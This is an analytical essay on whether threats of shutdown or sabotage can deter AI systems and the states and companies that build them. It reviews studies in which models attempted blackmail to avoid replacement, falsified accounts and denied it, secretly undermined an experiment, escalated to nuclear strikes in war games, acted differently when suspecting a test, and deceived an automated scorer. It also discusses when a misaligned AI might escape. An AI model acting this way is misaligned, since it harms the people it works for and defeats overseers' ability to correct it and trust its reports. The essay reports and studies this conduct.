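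Threats did not reliably work even when opponents believed them. The few that worked came from players who had already shown that they would follow through. But when Claude, which opponents usually found credible, played a copy of itself, the game turned nuclear by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2, which was also credible, played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pair played only one game, so the difference may be partly due to luck.

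GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline. The median of its highest escalation in each game rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. This resembles the case in the first section of an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon, because a player that is about to lose anyway gains nothing by restraint. But Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the other scenario details.

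These games are a weak guide to whether a kill switch would deter an AI. The threats were against imaginary countries, and the models had nothing at stake. Some scenarios said that a country could lose its allies by backing down, or that an opportunity might never return, so a player may have had good reason not to concede. The 268 actions include nuclear strikes as well as threats. Because every game began in a crisis, the figures measure how often a player made its opponent back down, and they leave out attacks that a player never attempted for fear of retaliation.

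### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", meaning harmful acts by a model working as an autonomous agent, tested models whose own future was under threat. In its best-known scenario, a model learned that a company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, and encouraged it to consider the long-term consequences. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both attempted blackmail 96 percent of the time.

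The prospect of replacement didn't restrain these models, but deterrence theory gives no reason to expect that it would. Deterrence relies on conditional threats, and the company was going to replace the model whether or not it behaved well.

In an independent replication posted on an AI safety forum in 2026, DeepSeek Chat attempted blackmail in 72 percent of runs when it faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's plans, and in 24 percent when it faced only the threat. In several smaller models, the threat alone led to blackmail in at most 1 percent of runs. These results fit the argument that an AI avoids shutdown mainly to pursue some other goal. They also fit a simpler explanation, that a prompt with more conflict makes a dramatic response more likely.

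In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1, GLM-4.5 and a large Qwen3 model each play a company's financial manager five times. They threatened each model with dismissal if the company made consecutive losses, and told it that its work might not be fully monitored. The model then had to report on two profitable years and three loss-making ones.

All 40 reports on the profitable years were accurate. Of the 60 reports on the loss-making years, 31 showed a false profit, and in 23 cases the model also overwrote the raw data. When Lu and colleagues confronted the models with evidence, all but GLM-4.5 denied having changed the data.

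Under this threat, the model faced punishment for honestly reporting a loss, and the obvious way to avoid it was to fake a profit. Comparing good and bad years doesn't show how much of the lying the threat caused, because a model might also make a loss-making company's accounts look better just to please the board. Still, an operator who threatens to dismiss a model for bad results should carefully check the results it reports.

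### What changed in newer models

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail on this evaluation. Anthropic now thinks the earlier blackmail came mainly from pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and that later safety training failed to discourage it. That safety training was mostly ordinary chat and had no examples of a model working as an agent.

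Anthropic trained a model on scenarios very similar to its tests, using responses in which the model had behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Adding the model's reasoning about its values to those responses cut the rate to 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour equally well.

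The forum replication covered 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs per condition. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 attempted blackmail in at most 1 percent of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99 percent, so not all newer models have improved. Zero attempts in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

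At Anthropic, the improvement came from training the models differently, not from a more convincing threat. Training can also have the opposite effect. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained to treat its continued operation as worth preserving, then tested in 36 conversations of up to eight turns. In one, the model argued strongly against being replaced, citing unfinished work and accumulated knowledge, but did not refuse or deceive anyone.

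How much a model would mind being shut down depends partly on how its developer trains it. Training a model to accept replacement removes its motive for blackmail, but also gives operators less leverage when they threaten to shut it down.

A model that behaves well on the blackmail test may still have harmful aims. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never attempted blackmail after training on similar scenarios, but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for other failures. In a test set in a fictional AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs, although the dispute was not about its own replacement. In one run, it reasoned that staff would notice open resistance and restart the experiment, so it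 hid what it was doing rather than give up.

### When behaving well avoids the penalty

The forum replication came closer to testing a conditional threat than most experiments did, because models were told in one condition that a compliance team would review their actions and in another that no human would. The table shows how often four of the models attempted blackmail.

| Model | No added instruction | Told of a review | Told of no review | Told not to endanger people |
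|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 71% | 95% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 94% | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The prospect of a review noticeably changed GPT-4.1's behavior but hardly affected DeepSeek V3.2's. An instruction not to endanger people had a larger effect on both. The message promised a review but no particular punishment. It is hard to tell whether GPT-4.1 held back to avoid the consequences, since it may have taken the mention of a compliance team as a hint to follow the rules.

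*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a test in which agents in a simulated world were told to fetch treasure. Several models complied far less often when the route led through lethal poison than when it was safe. The danger depended on what the agent did, since it could survive by staying out of the poison. This is some of the best evidence that a model may hold back from an act that would end its existence, at least in a simulation. But the agent's instructions required that act. A strong aversion to shutdown could likewise make an AI refuse useful work whenever the work seemed risky to it.

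### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July provide rare evidence about AI motives from outside staged scenarios about replacement. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how an automated scorer would judge their work, rather than to steal the answers. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI systems that were often unreliable.

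If METR is right, a threat of shutdown could have influenced these agents only because they wanted to pass. An agent shut down before it finishes cannot pass, so it might have had some reason to avoid shutdown. But many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. These agents would have failed anyway if they behaved well, so they had little to lose by being shut down.

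The agents expected a penalty for cheating. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got their answers, and they worked hard to deceive it. Some also risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments meant to gain information for the group. A threat against one agent might not deter it from doing something that could help hundreds of others. Making the tasks possible, or giving credit for reporting that a task was impossible, might have worked better than a more frightening penalty.

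### Role-play and wording

Language models learn from human writing, in which characters facing death plead, bargain and fight back. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while prompts that restricted how a model could describe itself reduced such language in most of them. The paper interprets this language as a repetition of how humans talk about survival, not as evidence that the models want to survive.

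Researchers have also tested whether models resist shutdown during a task. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews work by three research groups and concludes that behaviour resembling self-preservation can appear as a side effect of ordinary goal pursuit. None of the groups claims that today's models have a stake in their own existence.

Whether the model is playing a part makes little difference to the person it blackmails, but it matters more to anyone designing a threat. A model that imitates a cornered character may follow the way such stories usually go instead of weighing the chance of punishment. Machines in stories often resist when they learn they will be shut down, so a threat of shutdown could prompt the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

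Lu and colleagues ran a second experiment that shows how hard it is to separate motives from role-play. They gave 20 models 1,000 scenarios with a choice between an ethical act that might lead to the AI's shutdown and a harmful one that would preserve it. Each model had to write a "superficial thought" for users and a concealed "inner thought", and make a choice in both. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful act in 0.9 percent of its superficial thoughts and 92.7 percent of its inner ones.

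Lu and colleagues regard the inner thoughts as evidence of hidden reasoning that guides what a model does. However, asking a model to write the secret thoughts of an AI facing shutdown strongly encourages it to make up a scheming character. One smaller Qwen3 model showed the reverse pattern, choosing the harmful act in 25.3 percent of superficial thoughts and only 1.3 percent of inner ones. If the inner thoughts were its real reasoning, that model would have been hiding good intentions behind harmful public statements, which would be odd. More probably, the models interpreted an unusual writing task in different ways.

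A small change of wording can also affect a model's behavior more than the threat does. In another part of the survival simulation, where two agents were running out of energy, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 percent of trials. The rate was 16.7 percent when the prompt described the situation as a game. These figures match five and one out of six trials, so the exact rates mean little, but the gap is large. GPT-4.1 did not attack under either wording.

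### Models that suspect a test

A model that thinks it is in a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) cites studies, including Anthropic's from 2025, that found models acted differently when they judged a situation to be an evaluation. The paper also tried to measure this by asking four models, ten times each, whether they were in an evaluation or in real use. Claude Sonnet 4 consistently said it was in an evaluation, and GPT-5.2 did so in seven of ten runs, but the transcripts showed that the models had treated the question itself as a clue.

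Reading a model's reasoning can show that it suspects a test, but misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control simulated robots, found written suspicion in 19 percent of single-exchange hazardous episodes and 6 percent of those where the model acted step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test, compared with 39 percent of the others. But suspicion doesn't always make a model more careful. In one episode, a model noted that refusing might be the correct behaviour in an evaluation, then guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour the liquid anyway, and did so.

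Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the experiment in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test, and in four of the other eight. Lynch and colleagues found no clear effect, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a substantial one in either direction.

The same uncertainty applies to the newest models' good results. In the forum replication, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the blackmail scenario as a test and also explained why self-preservation would not justify blackmail. It may have refused solely because of that reasoning, but we cannot confirm this from its behaviour in the test.

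### Whether these results apply to deterrence

Different kinds of pressure produced similar failures, which is the strongest reason to take the experiments seriously. Models escalated in Payne's games, faked accounts in Lu and colleagues' experiments, and attempted blackmail in Anthropic's scenario. In each case, they had little or nothing to gain by holding back. This behavior roughly matches what the formal models predict for an AI with little to lose, and it is a useful warning to companies that already run such AI models as agents.

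The results are much weaker evidence that threats cannot work, because neither experiment tested a credible threat to shut a model down only if it misbehaved. The blackmail scenario presented replacement as settled, and the finance experiment penalised honesty. Lynch and colleagues also caution that they searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to the models they tested. Their rates therefore don't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

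Today's models differ from the strategic adversary assumed in deterrence theory. One sentence in the prompt cut GPT-4.1's blackmail rate from 91 to 9 percent, which suggests that its aims in that scenario were neither deep nor stable. An AI with lasting goals of its own would be harder to redirect with an instruction. It might respond more consistently to a well-designed threat, because it would weigh the consequences instead of following the tone of the prompt. But it would also be better at recognising tests, and could behave well in all of them while it waited for a real opportunity. Current experiments could therefore either underestimate or overestimate how well threats would work on such an AI.

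A more direct experiment would give a model the same chance to misbehave many times, while varying the stated probability of detection and whether shutdown followed only from misbehaviour. If the model weighs the penalty against the gain, it should misbehave much less once detection is likely enough, and a lower probability should be enough when it can avoid shutdown by behaving well. Researchers could test promises the same way, such as a promise to preserve a retired model's weights. They would have to repeat the experiment with several wordings, and include some threats against things the model has no reason to care about, to check that it was responding to the penalty and not just to a stern prompt.

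## Threatening the states and companies that build AI

Nobody can yet say with confidence what a misaligned AI would mind losing, but the fears of governments and companies are familiar. Some proposals therefore threaten the people who might build a dangerous AI. The best known is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

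### How MAIM would work

The main parties are the United States and China, and each would both make threats and face them. If either tried to use superintelligent AI to dominate the other, its rival would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The clearest example of such an attempt is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs take over all the research needed to build their successors. Rivals would have reason to fear that a country attempting this might turn a lead of a few months into permanent superiority, or might lose control of the AI it built.

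The response would climb a ladder of escalation:

- espionage, to find out what the rival is building
- covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run
- open cyberattacks
- physical strikes on data centres
- wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI

Starting with milder measures gives the other side a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile. States would also build data centres in rural areas, where a strike would kill fewer people. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as a standoff that may soon exist, and denies that it is calling for attacks.

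Despite its name, MAIM differs from both nuclear deterrence and the schemes for threatening an AI with mutual destruction.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Mutual destruction with an AI | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hold back | A rival government | A misaligned AI that is already running | A government that might seek dominance through AI |
| When the threat is carried out | After an attack | After the AI turns on people | Before the dangerous system is finished |
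| What it destroys | Cities and armed forces | Things that both people and the AI need | One AI project, at first |
| What it requires | Weapons that survive an attack | A device the AI cannot disarm | The ability to find and stop the project in time |

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. In both cases, one country acts before another has the weapon, so it doesn't need to be able to retaliate afterwards. MAIM aims to prevent a dangerous system from being built, and it offers no way to threaten an AI that has already escaped.

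### Where to draw the line

MIRI applied its checklist for deterrence to MAIM and found that the red line was the main weakness. A recursion is about the last moment when a rival could step in. There may also be no obvious point at which AI research becomes fully automated, because AI's share of the work is likely to rise smoothly. A line drawn earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, would be hard to separate from ordinary progress, because a model trained to be a better programmer will probably also be better at AI research. Developers also can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can grow after training as people give it better tools.

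Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They never defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce vague standards such as "reasonable" conduct.

These comparisons are only partly convincing. Everybody would notice a national blackout, but a country might complete much of a recursion before its rival found out. Vagueness also weakens the assurance that goes with a threat, because a government that can't tell which projects are safe from sabotage has less reason to choose a cautious one.

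MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Foreign governments can watch factories and buildings more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. But a line this early would also delay some of the benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines, which they expect to be easier to enforce with the inspections that MAIM encourages.

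### Seeing a rival's project in time

Rivals must detect and stop a project within what *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls the breakout time, how long a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could take only days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Suppose spies need six weeks to notice, leaders four weeks to decide and saboteurs three weeks to act. The response would take 13 weeks, so MAIM could stop a recursion that takes six months but not one that takes two months.

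Spies might also watch the wrong things. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM relies too heavily on tracking chips, computing power and data centres, when a breakthrough could come from a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. Tracking chips could also cause false alarms, for example if China stockpiled them for a national cloud service and American analysts mistook this for a bid for dominance.

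Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids are rare. Suppose two in every 100 large AI projects are real bids, and spies flag 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the harmless ones. For every 100 projects, they would flag an average of 1.8 real bids and 4.9 harmless projects, so nearly three in four alarms would be false.

Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it would need inspections to see. The state could instead threaten things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but governments have reason to resist such blackmail. Espionage doesn't need the rival's consent, but the secrets that reveal how close a rival is to superintelligence would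 also help the spying country build it first.

### What sabotage could achieve

Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are easy targets. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. A developer whose training run has been corrupted can return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. A few games are weak evidence, since the outcome depends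 on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

Physical attacks would do more damage, but threats to carry them out are less credible. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the saboteur can also be deterred. The United States said in a 2018 policy review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance than nuclear war. Most people also regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments grasp what is at stake, but it would have to change before the crisis.

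A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggested that stealing a model's weights could count as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is far less likely than a missile strike to start a war. But if the model is misaligned, two countries would then be running it instead of one.

### Whether a government would back down

Threats of sabotage have to outweigh an enormous prize. Suppose a government values dominance through AI at 100 and restraint at 20, and that sabotage would only delay its success, leaving it with 70. By the inequality from the first section, the threat works only if the government puts the probability of sabotage at 80/30 or more, which is about 2.7. A probability can't exceed 1, so the threat fails.

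Destroying the project for good might not be enough either. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country that halts its own AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. In the inequality, *P* then equals *C*, so the country may as well try unless it is certain to fail. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten something beyond the AI project, which could turn MAIM into a general war. MIRI accepts that a cautious government might still hold back, since leaders often dislike gambling even when the odds favour them.

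Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race. Such a government would have to spend money protecting its project, might choose less risky methods to avoid the worst sabotage, and would reveal its intentions if it refused all inspection. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM would slow a race, which is a weaker claim than that it would prevent one. The delay also helps only if developers use it to make AI safer, and a developer that expects sabotage might skip tests to finish sooner.

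Mazarr would replace the threats with promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. Both would also invest in resilience, including better cybersecurity and data centres that are hidden, dispersed and hardened against attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that would justify a war. In his view, MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over trying to win the race or limit its pace.

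Hendrycks and Khoja would instead leave data centres vulnerable so that each side can stop the other. Dispersed and hidden data centres are safer from foreign attack, but a misaligned AI that had spread across them would be harder to shut down.

### A race without a second strike

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about deterring AI developers. It uses a model to compare a nuclear standoff with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all mental work.

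In the nuclear case, a country can strike first at a cost *I*. With probability *π*, the strike disarms the enemy and wins a prize *V*. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and does damage *D*. Striking is therefore worth *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*. Waiting is worth 0, because peace continues, so striking pays only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

In the AI race, *I* is the cost of deploying an AGI, *π* is the chance that it is safe, and *D* is the damage to each country if it is not. Deploying first is again worth *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*. But Tan assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy, take the whole prize and impose the same risk of catastrophe. Waiting is therefore worth −(1 − *π*)*D*. The catastrophe term appears on both sides and cancels, so deploying first pays if

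*V* > *I* / *π*.

The table shows the prize needed when *I* is 1.

| *π* | *D* | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AGI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 202 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 100 | about 12 | about 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 200 | about 23 | about 1.1 |

More destructive retaliation makes a nuclear first strike less attractive, though most of that protection disappears if the attacker can reliably destroy the other side's weapons first. In the AI race, the prospect of a worse catastrophe deters nobody. Tan attributes this to the lack of a second strike. Safe AGI leaves the loser of the race too weak to retaliate, while unsafe AGI harms both countries whatever the loser does. With *π* at 0.5 and *D* at 100, a country will deploy for any prize above 2, even though it can expect a net loss unless the prize exceeds 102. Tan calls the range from 2 to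 102 the "suicide region".

The result depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If the prize in the same example is 50, deploying first is worth −26, while waiting is worth −50 if the rival deploys and 0 if it also waits. A country then does better to wait if it puts the chance of its rival deploying below 52 percent. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), as Tan summarises it, found that mutual restraint can be stable when the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that this describes the choice before a race starts, whereas his model begins with the race under way. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think it implausible that a rival is certain to race, and argue that a country can influence whether its rival races.

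Tan's model is therefore a better argument against relying on retaliation than against MAIM. A country that trusts its ability to stop a rival's project in time can safely wait. But good monitoring could also make things worse. Tan expects it to calm both sides while AGI is far off, and to cause a sprint near the end, when a country that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

### Penalties for companies

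Companies can be threatened with losing money. Under one of Tan's remedies, a developer would deposit a large sum before deploying an AGI and forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The rival doesn't share this loss, so the loss doesn't cancel out. In Tan's model, the penalty must be twice *D* to make a developer wait as long as would be best for both players together. He concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still raise the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile. He would also guarantee the loser a share of the winner's gains. With the figures used above, that share would have to be about 49.5 percent.

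A developer that thinks it is safer than its rivals is especially hard to restrain. Suppose it thinks it has a 60 percent chance of building a safe AGI and its rival has a 50 percent chance. If *D* is 100, going first reduces its expected loss by 10, so it would deploy at a cost of 1 even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

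### Kill switches as leverage over a developer

A proposal on an AI safety forum would give board members, company leaders, developers and several politicians each a remote kill switch for an AI company's systems. Any of them could threaten to halt the company's research and services until it met their safety demands. The more people who hold a switch, the more likely one of them is to have well-founded concerns and act on them. Governments could also hold switches for each other's leading laboratories, with an international agency checking that the switches work.

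Between governments, such a switch would fix some of MAIM's weaknesses. A threat to use it would be more credible, because it could stop a project without an explosion and the systems could be restored once the dispute was settled. It would also stop a misaligned AI still confined to those systems, which a fine would not. But a government could use the switch in a trade dispute or on the first day of a war, and a developer that expected this would have a strong motive to keep a secret data centre without a switch.

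Inside a company, the danger is that any single holder of a kill switch can make demands about anything. A politician might threaten a shutdown to win a contract for a supporter. One holder might demand that the company release a model while another demands that it withhold it. Nothing the company did would then prevent a shutdown, so the threat would no longer influence it.

Requiring several holders to agree would reduce these problems. Suppose there are ten holders, and each has a 2 percent chance a year of using the switch wrongly, independently of the others. If any one of them can shut the company down, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 18 percent a year. If three must act, it falls below 0.1 percent. If each holder has an even chance of acting in a real emergency, requiring three lowers the chance of a shutdown only from 99.9 to about 95 percent. However, a lone board member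 with a good reason to worry would lose most of their leverage.

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* describes a design in which the model's weights stay encrypted and a set number of anonymous people hold shares of the key. Anonymity makes the holders harder for an AI or a developer to bribe or attack. But it makes the switch better suited to stopping an AI than to threatening its developer, because a company can't easily negotiate with people it can't identify, and nobody can hold them accountable for a bad decision.

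### What threatening people gains and loses

The main advantage of threatening people rather than an AI is that the deterrer knows far more about the target. Governments and companies have assets to lose and want to survive, so the deterrer doesn't have to guess whether they care about being shut down. They can also read a treaty and communicate during a crisis. Courts and inspectors can monitor a company, and diplomats can explain to a rival what would end a crisis.

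But the target can retaliate, and a failed threat against a government could lead to a war between nuclear powers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war as a catastrophic risk of AI in its own right. This danger seems much smaller when a government threatens a company under its own laws, so deposits and domestic kill switches are safer places to start than missiles aimed at data centres.

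Threatening builders also gives people no direct control over the AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that a regime of mutual sabotage would leave the world vulnerable to misalignment even if it settled the rivalry between states. A permitted model could still turn out to be misaligned. If it escaped, its developer would probably be as eager to stop it as anyone else, so more pressure on the developer would achieve little.

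A foreign government's threat to destroy a data centre could give a misaligned AI running there more reason to escape early, because the AI is at risk however well it behaves. Sabotage that pauses the project but leaves the weights intact would give it less reason to escape than a strike that destroys them.
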